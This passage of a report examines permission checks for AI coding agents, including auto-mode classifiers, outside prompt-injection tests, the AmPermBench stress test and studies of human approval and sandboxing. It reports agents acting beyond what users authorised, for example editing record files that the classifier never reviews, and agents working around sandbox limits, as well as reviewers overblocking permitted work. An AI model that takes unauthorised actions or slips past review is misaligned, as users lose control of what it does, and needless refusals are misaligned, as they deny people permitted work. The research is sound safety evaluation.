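Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A model rated how serious each harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and some may have switched to manual approval because the work was risky.

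### Two tests by outside companies

Anthropic has also published results from two outside companies. One of them, the British AI safety company Apollo Research, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of the attacks that had succeeded. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about the environment, such as whether a repository is public and what state its files are in.

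Apollo then retested the classifier, including on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. Of these unseen attacks, the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This may slightly overstate the improvement, because Anthropic had studied some of the attacks. If the classifier had initially missed 12% of the unseen attacks too, it would now miss about 8% of them. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find failures.

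For the other test, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to measure prompt injection in Claude Code and Codex. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, withheld them from Anthropic and ran each one ten times against each model. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data.

| Set-up | Attacks that succeeded |
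|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models with permission checks off | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with full access | 19.03% |

The absence of successful attacks is weak evidence that the classifier works, because fewer than one attack in a thousand succeeded against Anthropic's models even with the checks off. Auto mode also includes a probe that scans tool results for planted instructions and warns the agent about them, and the test didn't measure the two safeguards separately. The ten runs of each scenario also aren't independent tests. If each scenario counts only once, 72 scenarios without a successful attack are still compatible with a success rate of about 4% on new scenarios.

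The Codex results show more about a reviewer's effect, because many attacks succeeded without one. Auto-review mode reduced successful attacks by about 70%, far less than one might expect from a recall of 99.3%. Some of the remaining attacks may never have reached the reviewer, which sees only certain actions. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection for both products, so the test left out protections built into the companies' browser tools. OpenAI released a new version of auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

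A count of prevented harms can also mislead if it includes operations blocked by default. In one of Jing and colleagues' tests, a small model that had to give its findings in a set format stopped all 80 forbidden operations but judged only 22 of them correctly. Its answers in the other 58 cases were unusable, so the software blocked those operations by default. The same fault stopped most of the permitted operations, and only 10 out of 80 went ahead. When the researchers forced the model to answer in a valid format, it still stopped all 80 forbidden operations and let 71 of the 80 permitted ones through.

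### The AmPermBench stress test

Researchers who don't build either product reported the highest miss rate. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in April 2026 on a benchmark they call AmPermBench. It contains 128 requests, each to delete old branches, cancel jobs, restart services or clear out stored files. The requests vary in how precisely they name the target, how many things they might cover and how much is at stake.

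The researchers worked out what each request authorised from its ticket number, the owner and the environment. They placed forbidden targets next to permitted ones. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel their old job for ticket 4812. That job is "job-dev-4812-a", and the agent must not cancel "job-dev-4812-s". Everything ran in containers with imitation services.

The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 142 affected a target outside what the user had authorised.

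| Actions | Unauthorised | Allowed | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 142 | 115 | 81.0% |
| The 160 that the classifier reviewed | 91 | 64 | 70.3% |
| The 93 file edits, which it never reviewed | 51 | 51 | 100% |

Auto mode exempts file edits from review, and these edits made up 36.8% of all actions. The benchmark's imitation services kept their records in project files. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for a service, it often edited the records directly, which had the same effect as the command.

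How much this gap matters depends on the project. Editing a file on a programmer's machine doesn't normally delete anything from a company's cloud storage, but Ji and colleagues point out that some teams keep project files that control live infrastructure or data pipelines. The gap also affected the chores very unevenly. Clearing out stored files accounted for 78 of the 115 misses, 49 of them through edits. On the other three chores together, auto mode missed 37 of 58 unauthorised actions, about 64%.

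### Why 17% and 81% can both be right

Leaving out the edits lowers the miss rate only from 81% to 70%, so most of the difference from Anthropic's 17% has other causes, mainly the choice of cases. Anthropic's 52 actions arose in ordinary work and struck somebody as wrong. Ji and colleagues built their cases so that permitted and forbidden targets were hard to tell apart. They say their result reflects a different workload and does not contradict Anthropic's figure.

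A classifier's measured miss rate depends strongly on the share of borderline cases in the test set. Suppose a classifier misses 70% of borderline cases and 10% of clear ones. The same classifier would have a miss rate of about 17% on a test set with 12% borderline cases and 70% on one made up entirely of borderline cases.

The classifier also lacked facts it needed. The list of jobs and their owners appears in a tool result, which Claude Code does not pass to the classifier. A command to cancel the wrong job therefore looks like a command to cancel the right one, and the user did ask to cancel something. The classifier missed 77.6% of cases where the request might cover many targets and 94.4% of those where it named one. Ji and colleagues suggest that the classifier was reacting to the size of an operation without checking each target, but caution that the mix of chores explains part of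 the difference.

When more was at stake, the classifier blocked more actions but was not much more accurate. Its miss rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, while the share of authorised actions it blocked rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. Over the whole benchmark, the agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely in auto mode and 29.7% with no checks.

The model Claude Opus used the researchers' lists to decide which actions were unauthorised. A person who checked 50 of its labels agreed with 44, and reversing the other six would have changed the overall rate by less than 1.5 percentage points. A more important limit is that the figures describe an older version of the classifier. Anthropic has since changed the classifier's model and given it more information about repositories.

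A later test in *Shall We Approve?* found that auto mode still prevented little harm when the danger was inside a program the user had asked the agent to run. Under auto mode, 62.7% of the tasks with hidden damage ended in harm, compared with 71.6% with no checks. On a broader set of 682 tasks, the shares were 14.8% and 19.7%. The test used the official Claude Code program but with an OpenAI model as the classifier, so the results reflect auto mode's design more than the product Anthropic sells. When Caper replaced the built-in check and the models stayed the same, the share of tasks ending in harm fell to 6.9% on the first set and 10.0% on the second.

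## How much legitimate work each kind of rule stops

Blocking harmless actions wastes time and can also make people less safe, because a user who grows tired of a check can loosen it or turn it off. A check's false positive rate can therefore affect how many dangerous actions get through.

Suppose a check misses a share $\beta$ of dangerous actions while it is on, and people turn it off in a share $s$ of their sessions. If dangerous actions are equally common whether it is on or off, the share that goes ahead is

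$$s + (1-s)\beta$$

If a strict check misses 5% of dangerous actions but people turn it off in a quarter of sessions, about 29% of dangerous actions get through. A lenient check that misses 17% lets fewer through if nobody turns it off. At these miss rates, the strict check lets more through than the lenient one once people turn it off in more than about 13% of sessions.

### Loosened rules and skipped checks

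Manual approval interrupts people more than any other check, because they have to answer prompts for harmless actions too. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it asks them to approve. The company infers that many users approve commands by reflex, but these figures alone don't establish that. If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, an attentive user would also approve nearly all of them, and people may reject a plan because they prefer another design.

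Settings files are better evidence, because they record people removing the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic adds that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% allow any command for an interpreter such as Python, which permits almost as much. It isn't clear whether these are shares of all active users, in which case nearly half had given up most of the check's protection, or only of those with a rule, in which case about a quarter of all active users had.

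Some people skip the prompts altogether. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and that 62% of users had used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in showing that manual prompts work badly. It also doesn't say how many of the unchecked sessions ran on a disposable machine, where skipping the checks may be sensible. (Auto mode has since become the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).)

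OpenAI saw the same habits in its own traffic, including the broad Python rules. Trębacz and colleagues also found a settings file that always allowed a command for starting another Codex agent with its restrictions off, which makes every other rule in the file pointless.

Lists of approved commands can be frustrating too. Vorwerck (2026) interviewed Anthropic customers for the company's blog in *Running auto mode in production*. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, described maintaining such lists by hand and seeing Claude Code reject commands that pass one program's output to another. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, disliked permission prompts, but the company considered it too dangerous to skip them. One engineer built a substitute that sent each action to a small model, which approved about 90% and referred the sensitive ones to a person.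 Anthropic chose these customers for publicity, so their accounts help explain why people want fewer interruptions but aren't a fair sample of how well auto mode works.

### How carefully people review

Moving decisions from people to a classifier makes sense only if the people weren't catching much. In Anthropic's test with 1,053 paid testers, people refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode blocked 89%. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only six that auto mode allowed, which implies that both stopped 137 and both missed 110. Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943, but people would still have had to answer every prompt.

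The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that their answers to permission prompts mattered, so they may have concentrated on the coding and treated the prompts as a formality. Fatigue explains only part of the result, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. The later fall in refusals fits fatigue, but it could also occur because people who click quickly are more likely to reach fifty prompts.

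People did much better in an independent study. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the user's tasks, and the other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond them.

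Participants who had to approve every action stopped 59.6% of the unrequested ones. Another group had to approve only the ten actions that a model had flagged, and stopped 53.9% of the unrequested ones. The model had flagged all seven unrequested actions, so a participant had approved each one that went ahead in this group.

These rates aren't directly comparable with the 13.6%. Yan's prompts explained each action in plain language, and a person might welcome some of the unrequested actions. For example, 30 of the 34 people who approved every action let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight.

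Yan found no sign that people review more carefully when they see fewer prompts. People shown ten prompts approved 46.1% of the unrequested actions, while those shown 18 approved 40.3%. A third group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Overall, they stopped only 97 of 245 unrequested actions. Yan cautions that this group's approval rate isn't directly comparable with the others', because each person's rules determined which prompts they saw. A session of at most 18 prompts may also be too short for people to tire.

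Manual approval also stops some legitimate work, even when people are attentive. Participants who reviewed every action refused about 6% of the necessary ones, compared with about 3% among participants whose approval prompts a model had filtered.

Anthropic's comparison of flagged real sessions is harder to interpret. Anthropic found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of the flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. It counted harms that its grading model scored at 7 or more out of 10, such as deleting rows from a production database. The gap held at every severity level it tested. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share their data.

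These figures are hard to compare, mainly because they are shares of flagged sessions and Anthropic doesn't report how often it flagged each kind. If it had flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions, known harms would have occurred in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto-mode sessions, so auto mode would have the higher rate instead of the lower one.

### A small error rate over a long session

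The original classifier in auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff. If its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one wrong block in $n$ harmless actions is

$$1-(1-0.004)^n$$

Over 200 checked actions, the chance of at least one mistaken refusal is about 55%. An agent that works for several hours will therefore often meet one, even though any single action is rarely refused by mistake.

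Most of the classifier's blocks may also be mistakes. Let $\pi$ be the share of actions that are dangerous, $\beta$ the false negative rate and $f$ the false positive rate. The share of blocks that are right is

$$\frac{\pi(1-\beta)}{\pi(1-\beta)+(1-\pi)f}$$

Nobody has measured $\pi$ for ordinary work, so the table shows results for three assumed values. It uses Anthropic's measured rates for $\beta$ (17%) and $f$ (0.4%).

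| Dangerous actions in 10,000 | Dangerous actions blocked | Harmless actions blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 40 | 2% |
| 10 | 8.3 | 40 | 17% |
| 100 | 83 | 40 | 68% |

If ten in 10,000 actions are dangerous, about one in six of the classifier's blocks is correct. A user who checks six blocks and finds five mistaken may decide the classifier is useless and turn it off, even though it stops most of the dangerous actions.

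The same arithmetic explains why Anthropic added a second stage even though it means blocking fewer dangerous actions. In the middle row, the overcautious first stage alone would block 9.3 of the ten dangerous actions and about 850 harmless ones. Adding the second stage lets through roughly one more dangerous action and about 810 more harmless ones.

The number of denials is therefore weak evidence of how much harm a classifier prevents. Gusto, a business software company, found an auto mode denial in about 10% of its session transcripts, and Vorwerck presents this as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". But with a false positive rate of 0.4%, false positives alone would cause a denial in about 10% of sessions with 26 checked actions each. Someone would have to read the denials to find out whether any prevented harm.

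OpenAI's reviewer has fewer chances to make a mistake, because the sandbox handles most actions without it. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved by hand. If it reviews 7% of actions, as in the snapshot of 720 boundary crossings, it would review about 14 of 200 actions and have about a 12% chance of refusing at least one request the user would have approved. Some of those refusals may be right, since users also approve dangerous requests.

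Wrong blocks are far more common when permitted and forbidden actions look alike. On Ji and colleagues' benchmark of deliberately ambiguous chores, auto mode blocked 22 of 111 authorised actions (19.8%), according to a summary in besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* At that rate, the chance of at least one wrong block in ten authorised actions would be about 89%. The classifier also missed most unauthorised actions on this benchmark, so changing its strictness would reduce one kind of error but increase the other.

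### When the agent can try another route

Because a refused agent in auto mode can usually retry, Anthropic calls the classifier's false positives "survivable".

If every wrong block stopped the work, about 55% of sessions with 200 checked actions would end early. That share would fall to about 33% if the agent found another way after half of its wrong blocks, and to about 8% if it did so after nine in ten. Anthropic says that Claude usually finds an alternative but gives no rate. OpenAI reports that Codex finds one after more than half of the denials it receives, but that figure includes correct denials.

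Making mistakes cheaper also lets a developer set a stricter check. Let $p$ be the probability that an action is dangerous, $c$ the cost of wrongly blocking it and $L$ the loss if a dangerous action goes ahead. Blocking is worthwhile when the expected loss exceeds the expected cost of a mistake:

$$pL > (1-p)c \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{c}{c+L}$$

Suppose a dangerous deletion would destroy ten hours of work. If a wrong block wastes an eight-hour overnight run, the check should block only when the deletion is at least 44% likely to be dangerous. If a wrong block delays the agent by only ten seconds, the check should block whenever that likelihood is above about 0.03%. This assumes an hour of the agent's time is worth as much as an hour of lost work, which probably overstates the harm of blocking.

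A retry doesn't help if the task requires the refused action. An agent that can't download a package from one server can try another, but an agent asked to send a report to a particular partner can't send it elsewhere. If the classifier doesn't recognise the partner's server as trusted, it will probably refuse every attempt.

Repeated refusals are therefore a useful warning. Auto mode asks the user to step in after three denials in a row or twenty in total. If mistakes were independent, a 0.4% error rate would take about 5,000 harmless actions on average to produce twenty denials, and three in a row would almost never happen. When a session reaches either limit, the cause is more likely to be persistent, such as a missing entry in the list of trusted places or an agent that keeps attempting something dangerous.

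Some users accept more interruptions when a mistake could do serious damage. An engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode and checks each tool call himself when he works on production infrastructure. Anthropic also recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to such infrastructure.

### Refusing people who have permission

Being wrongly refused is especially frustrating for a user who has done everything needed to get permission. Jing and colleagues designed their benchmark, AuthorizationPairs, to count these refusals as well as wrong approvals. They warn that users who are wrongly refused again and again may disable the check or grant broader permissions, though they don't measure how often this happens.

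The larger test set has 1,215 requests under published access-control policies, which permit 767 of them and forbid 448. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which made no mistakes on the benchmark's written scenarios, refused 174 of the permitted requests here, almost a quarter. In one, an employee called Diana asked to view an expense she had submitted. The model missed that she had permission indirectly, since the policy lets anyone who submits an expense edit it and anyone who can edit an expense view it.

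Qwen3.5-27B did much better, with ten wrong refusals and one wrong approval. Jing and colleagues calculated that also requiring approval from gpt-oss-safeguard would have prevented the wrong approval but blocked another 171 permitted requests.

That trade-off would be worse in ordinary work, where forbidden requests are much rarer than in this test. If one request in 1,000 were forbidden and the error rates stayed the same, the extra reviewer would refuse about 100,000 permitted requests for each forbidden one it stopped. This estimate is very rough because it depends on a single wrong approval. A fixed rule for the kind of request that the better model gets wrong would probably stop less legitimate work than having a second reviewer check every request.

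Improving a reviewer can also make it stop permitted work that people rely on. When Jing and colleagues changed how a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, gave its verdict, 71 of 80 permitted operations went ahead, up from 60. The new version allowed thirteen operations that the old one had stopped, but it stopped two that the old one had allowed. One of these was a $75 refund by an employee with authority for refunds up to $100. Jing and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a set of permitted requests beforehand and rejecting any update that blocks one of them.

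### What strict limits cost programming agents

Fixed rules often block too much because they can't express what their author wants. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examines security rules that people write in CLAUDE.md files. Some of these rules concern content, such as "never commit secrets", but Claude Code's permission patterns don't inspect content. A user who enforces that rule with a pattern must either block all commits or allow them all. An automatic classifier estimated that the built-in controls could cover 16.6% of the rules, and human labels suggest that the true share is well below that.

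Fixed limits on a whole environment also need upkeep. Anthropic describes sandboxing as "safe but high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires network or host access breaks the isolation. Anthropic wrote this while promoting an alternative, but an outside experiment has since measured how much work strict limits prevent.

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve programming agents on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks. Each agent attempted each task three times under three policies. The open policy gave it administrator rights, the whole internet and a writable file system. The next policy removed only the administrator rights. The strictest also limited the network to about 205 domains that developers commonly use, made most system folders read-only and removed further privileges. The operating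 system enforced these limits, and nobody told the agents about them, so they learned of a limit only when something failed.

Under the strictest policy, the share of tasks completed fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, depending on the agent, and the cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in completion but the largest rise in cost.

The strictest policy made seven tasks impossible because it forbids something they required. The researchers confirmed that the other 82 could still be solved within the rules. The runs on those 82 tasks ended as follows.

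| Outcome | Open policy | No administrator rights | Strictest policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

Removing administrator rights caused 5.6 of the 7.4 points lost. The network list, the read-only folders and the other restrictions together accounted for the remaining 1.8. On these tasks, limiting where an agent could write and connect therefore reduced its success only slightly, as long as a permitted route existed. Terminal-Bench normally gives agents full control of a container, so its tasks may depend on administrator rights more than everyday programming does.

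Agents seldom gave up when they hit a restriction. Runs that hit the network restriction averaged 10.5 blocked connections. In a closer study of two tasks, the restrictions roughly tripled the median cost, mostly because the agent built a workaround, such as compiling its tools from source. An error message listing the permitted servers might have prevented some of this work, but Davidovich and colleagues didn't test that.

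An operator can predict much of the legitimate work a rule will stop before running an agent. On the 50 tasks whose standard solution still worked under the strictest policy, the success rate fell only slightly, from 73.8% to 71.8%. On the 32 tasks for which the researchers had to write a new solution, it fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. A team could similarly run its usual build and tests in a sandbox first, then permit the legitimate hosts and folders they need. A classifier's mistakes are harder to fix this way, because they may not recur in the same place.

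These results come from one benchmark, and the researchers' company, Accomplish AI, funded the work. Davidovich and colleagues measured how much legitimate work the restrictions stopped, but not how much harm they prevented.

### Fixed checks that help an agent finish

Blocking an action that would have ruined a task can also help an agent complete it. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested this with a customer-service agent for a simulated airline. The airline has written policies about cancellations, baggage and passengers, but its booking tools don't enforce them. If the agent tries to cancel a ticket against policy, the tool cancels it and reports success. In the initial tests with GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper model, 78% of failures left the database in the wrong state without any error message.

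Reddy and colleagues added four *gates*, small programs that check a proposed change against the database before the tool runs. The cancellation gate, for example, looks up the fare, the timing, the insurance and whether the passenger has already flown part of the trip. Code enforces these rules, but they depend on facts about the booking, not on where the action takes effect. When a gate refuses a change, it returns a reason, so the agent can revise its plan.

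| Model | Tasks completed without gates | Tasks completed with gates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, repeated with new random seeds | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.2% | 71.6% |

The repeat makes the gain for GPT-4o-mini fairly convincing, at least on these 50 tasks. Nobody has repeated the GPT-5.2 test, and its 95% interval runs from almost no gain to about 21 points. The gates also made GPT-4o-mini more consistent, raising its chance of completing a task on all five attempts from 8% to 26%.

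The gain came mostly from tasks where a gate blocked something. On those, GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. Part of the gain may be due to the reasons included in the gates' refusals, since Reddy and colleagues didn't compare them with refusals without reasons. They also wrote the gates from the same policies that the benchmark tests, so the gates might help less on new tasks.

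Gates add little when a tool already enforces its own rules. In a simulated shop whose tools reject forbidden changes, the success rate was 62.5% without gates and 57.8% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Reddy and colleagues attribute most of the drop to a bug that made a gate refuse corrected requests the tool would have accepted. Even after a correct refusal, the agent may not recover. On one airline task, the same gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which failed all five attempts.

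The gates varied in quality. Reddy and colleagues counted a block as right if the benchmark's reference solution also avoided the change. All 161 of the cancellation gate's blocks were right, but 40 of the baggage gate's 42 were wrong. Both gates are deterministic, so the baggage gate would make the same mistakes every time. The set of gates still raised overall success, so a developer who looked only at that result could have kept the baggage gate.
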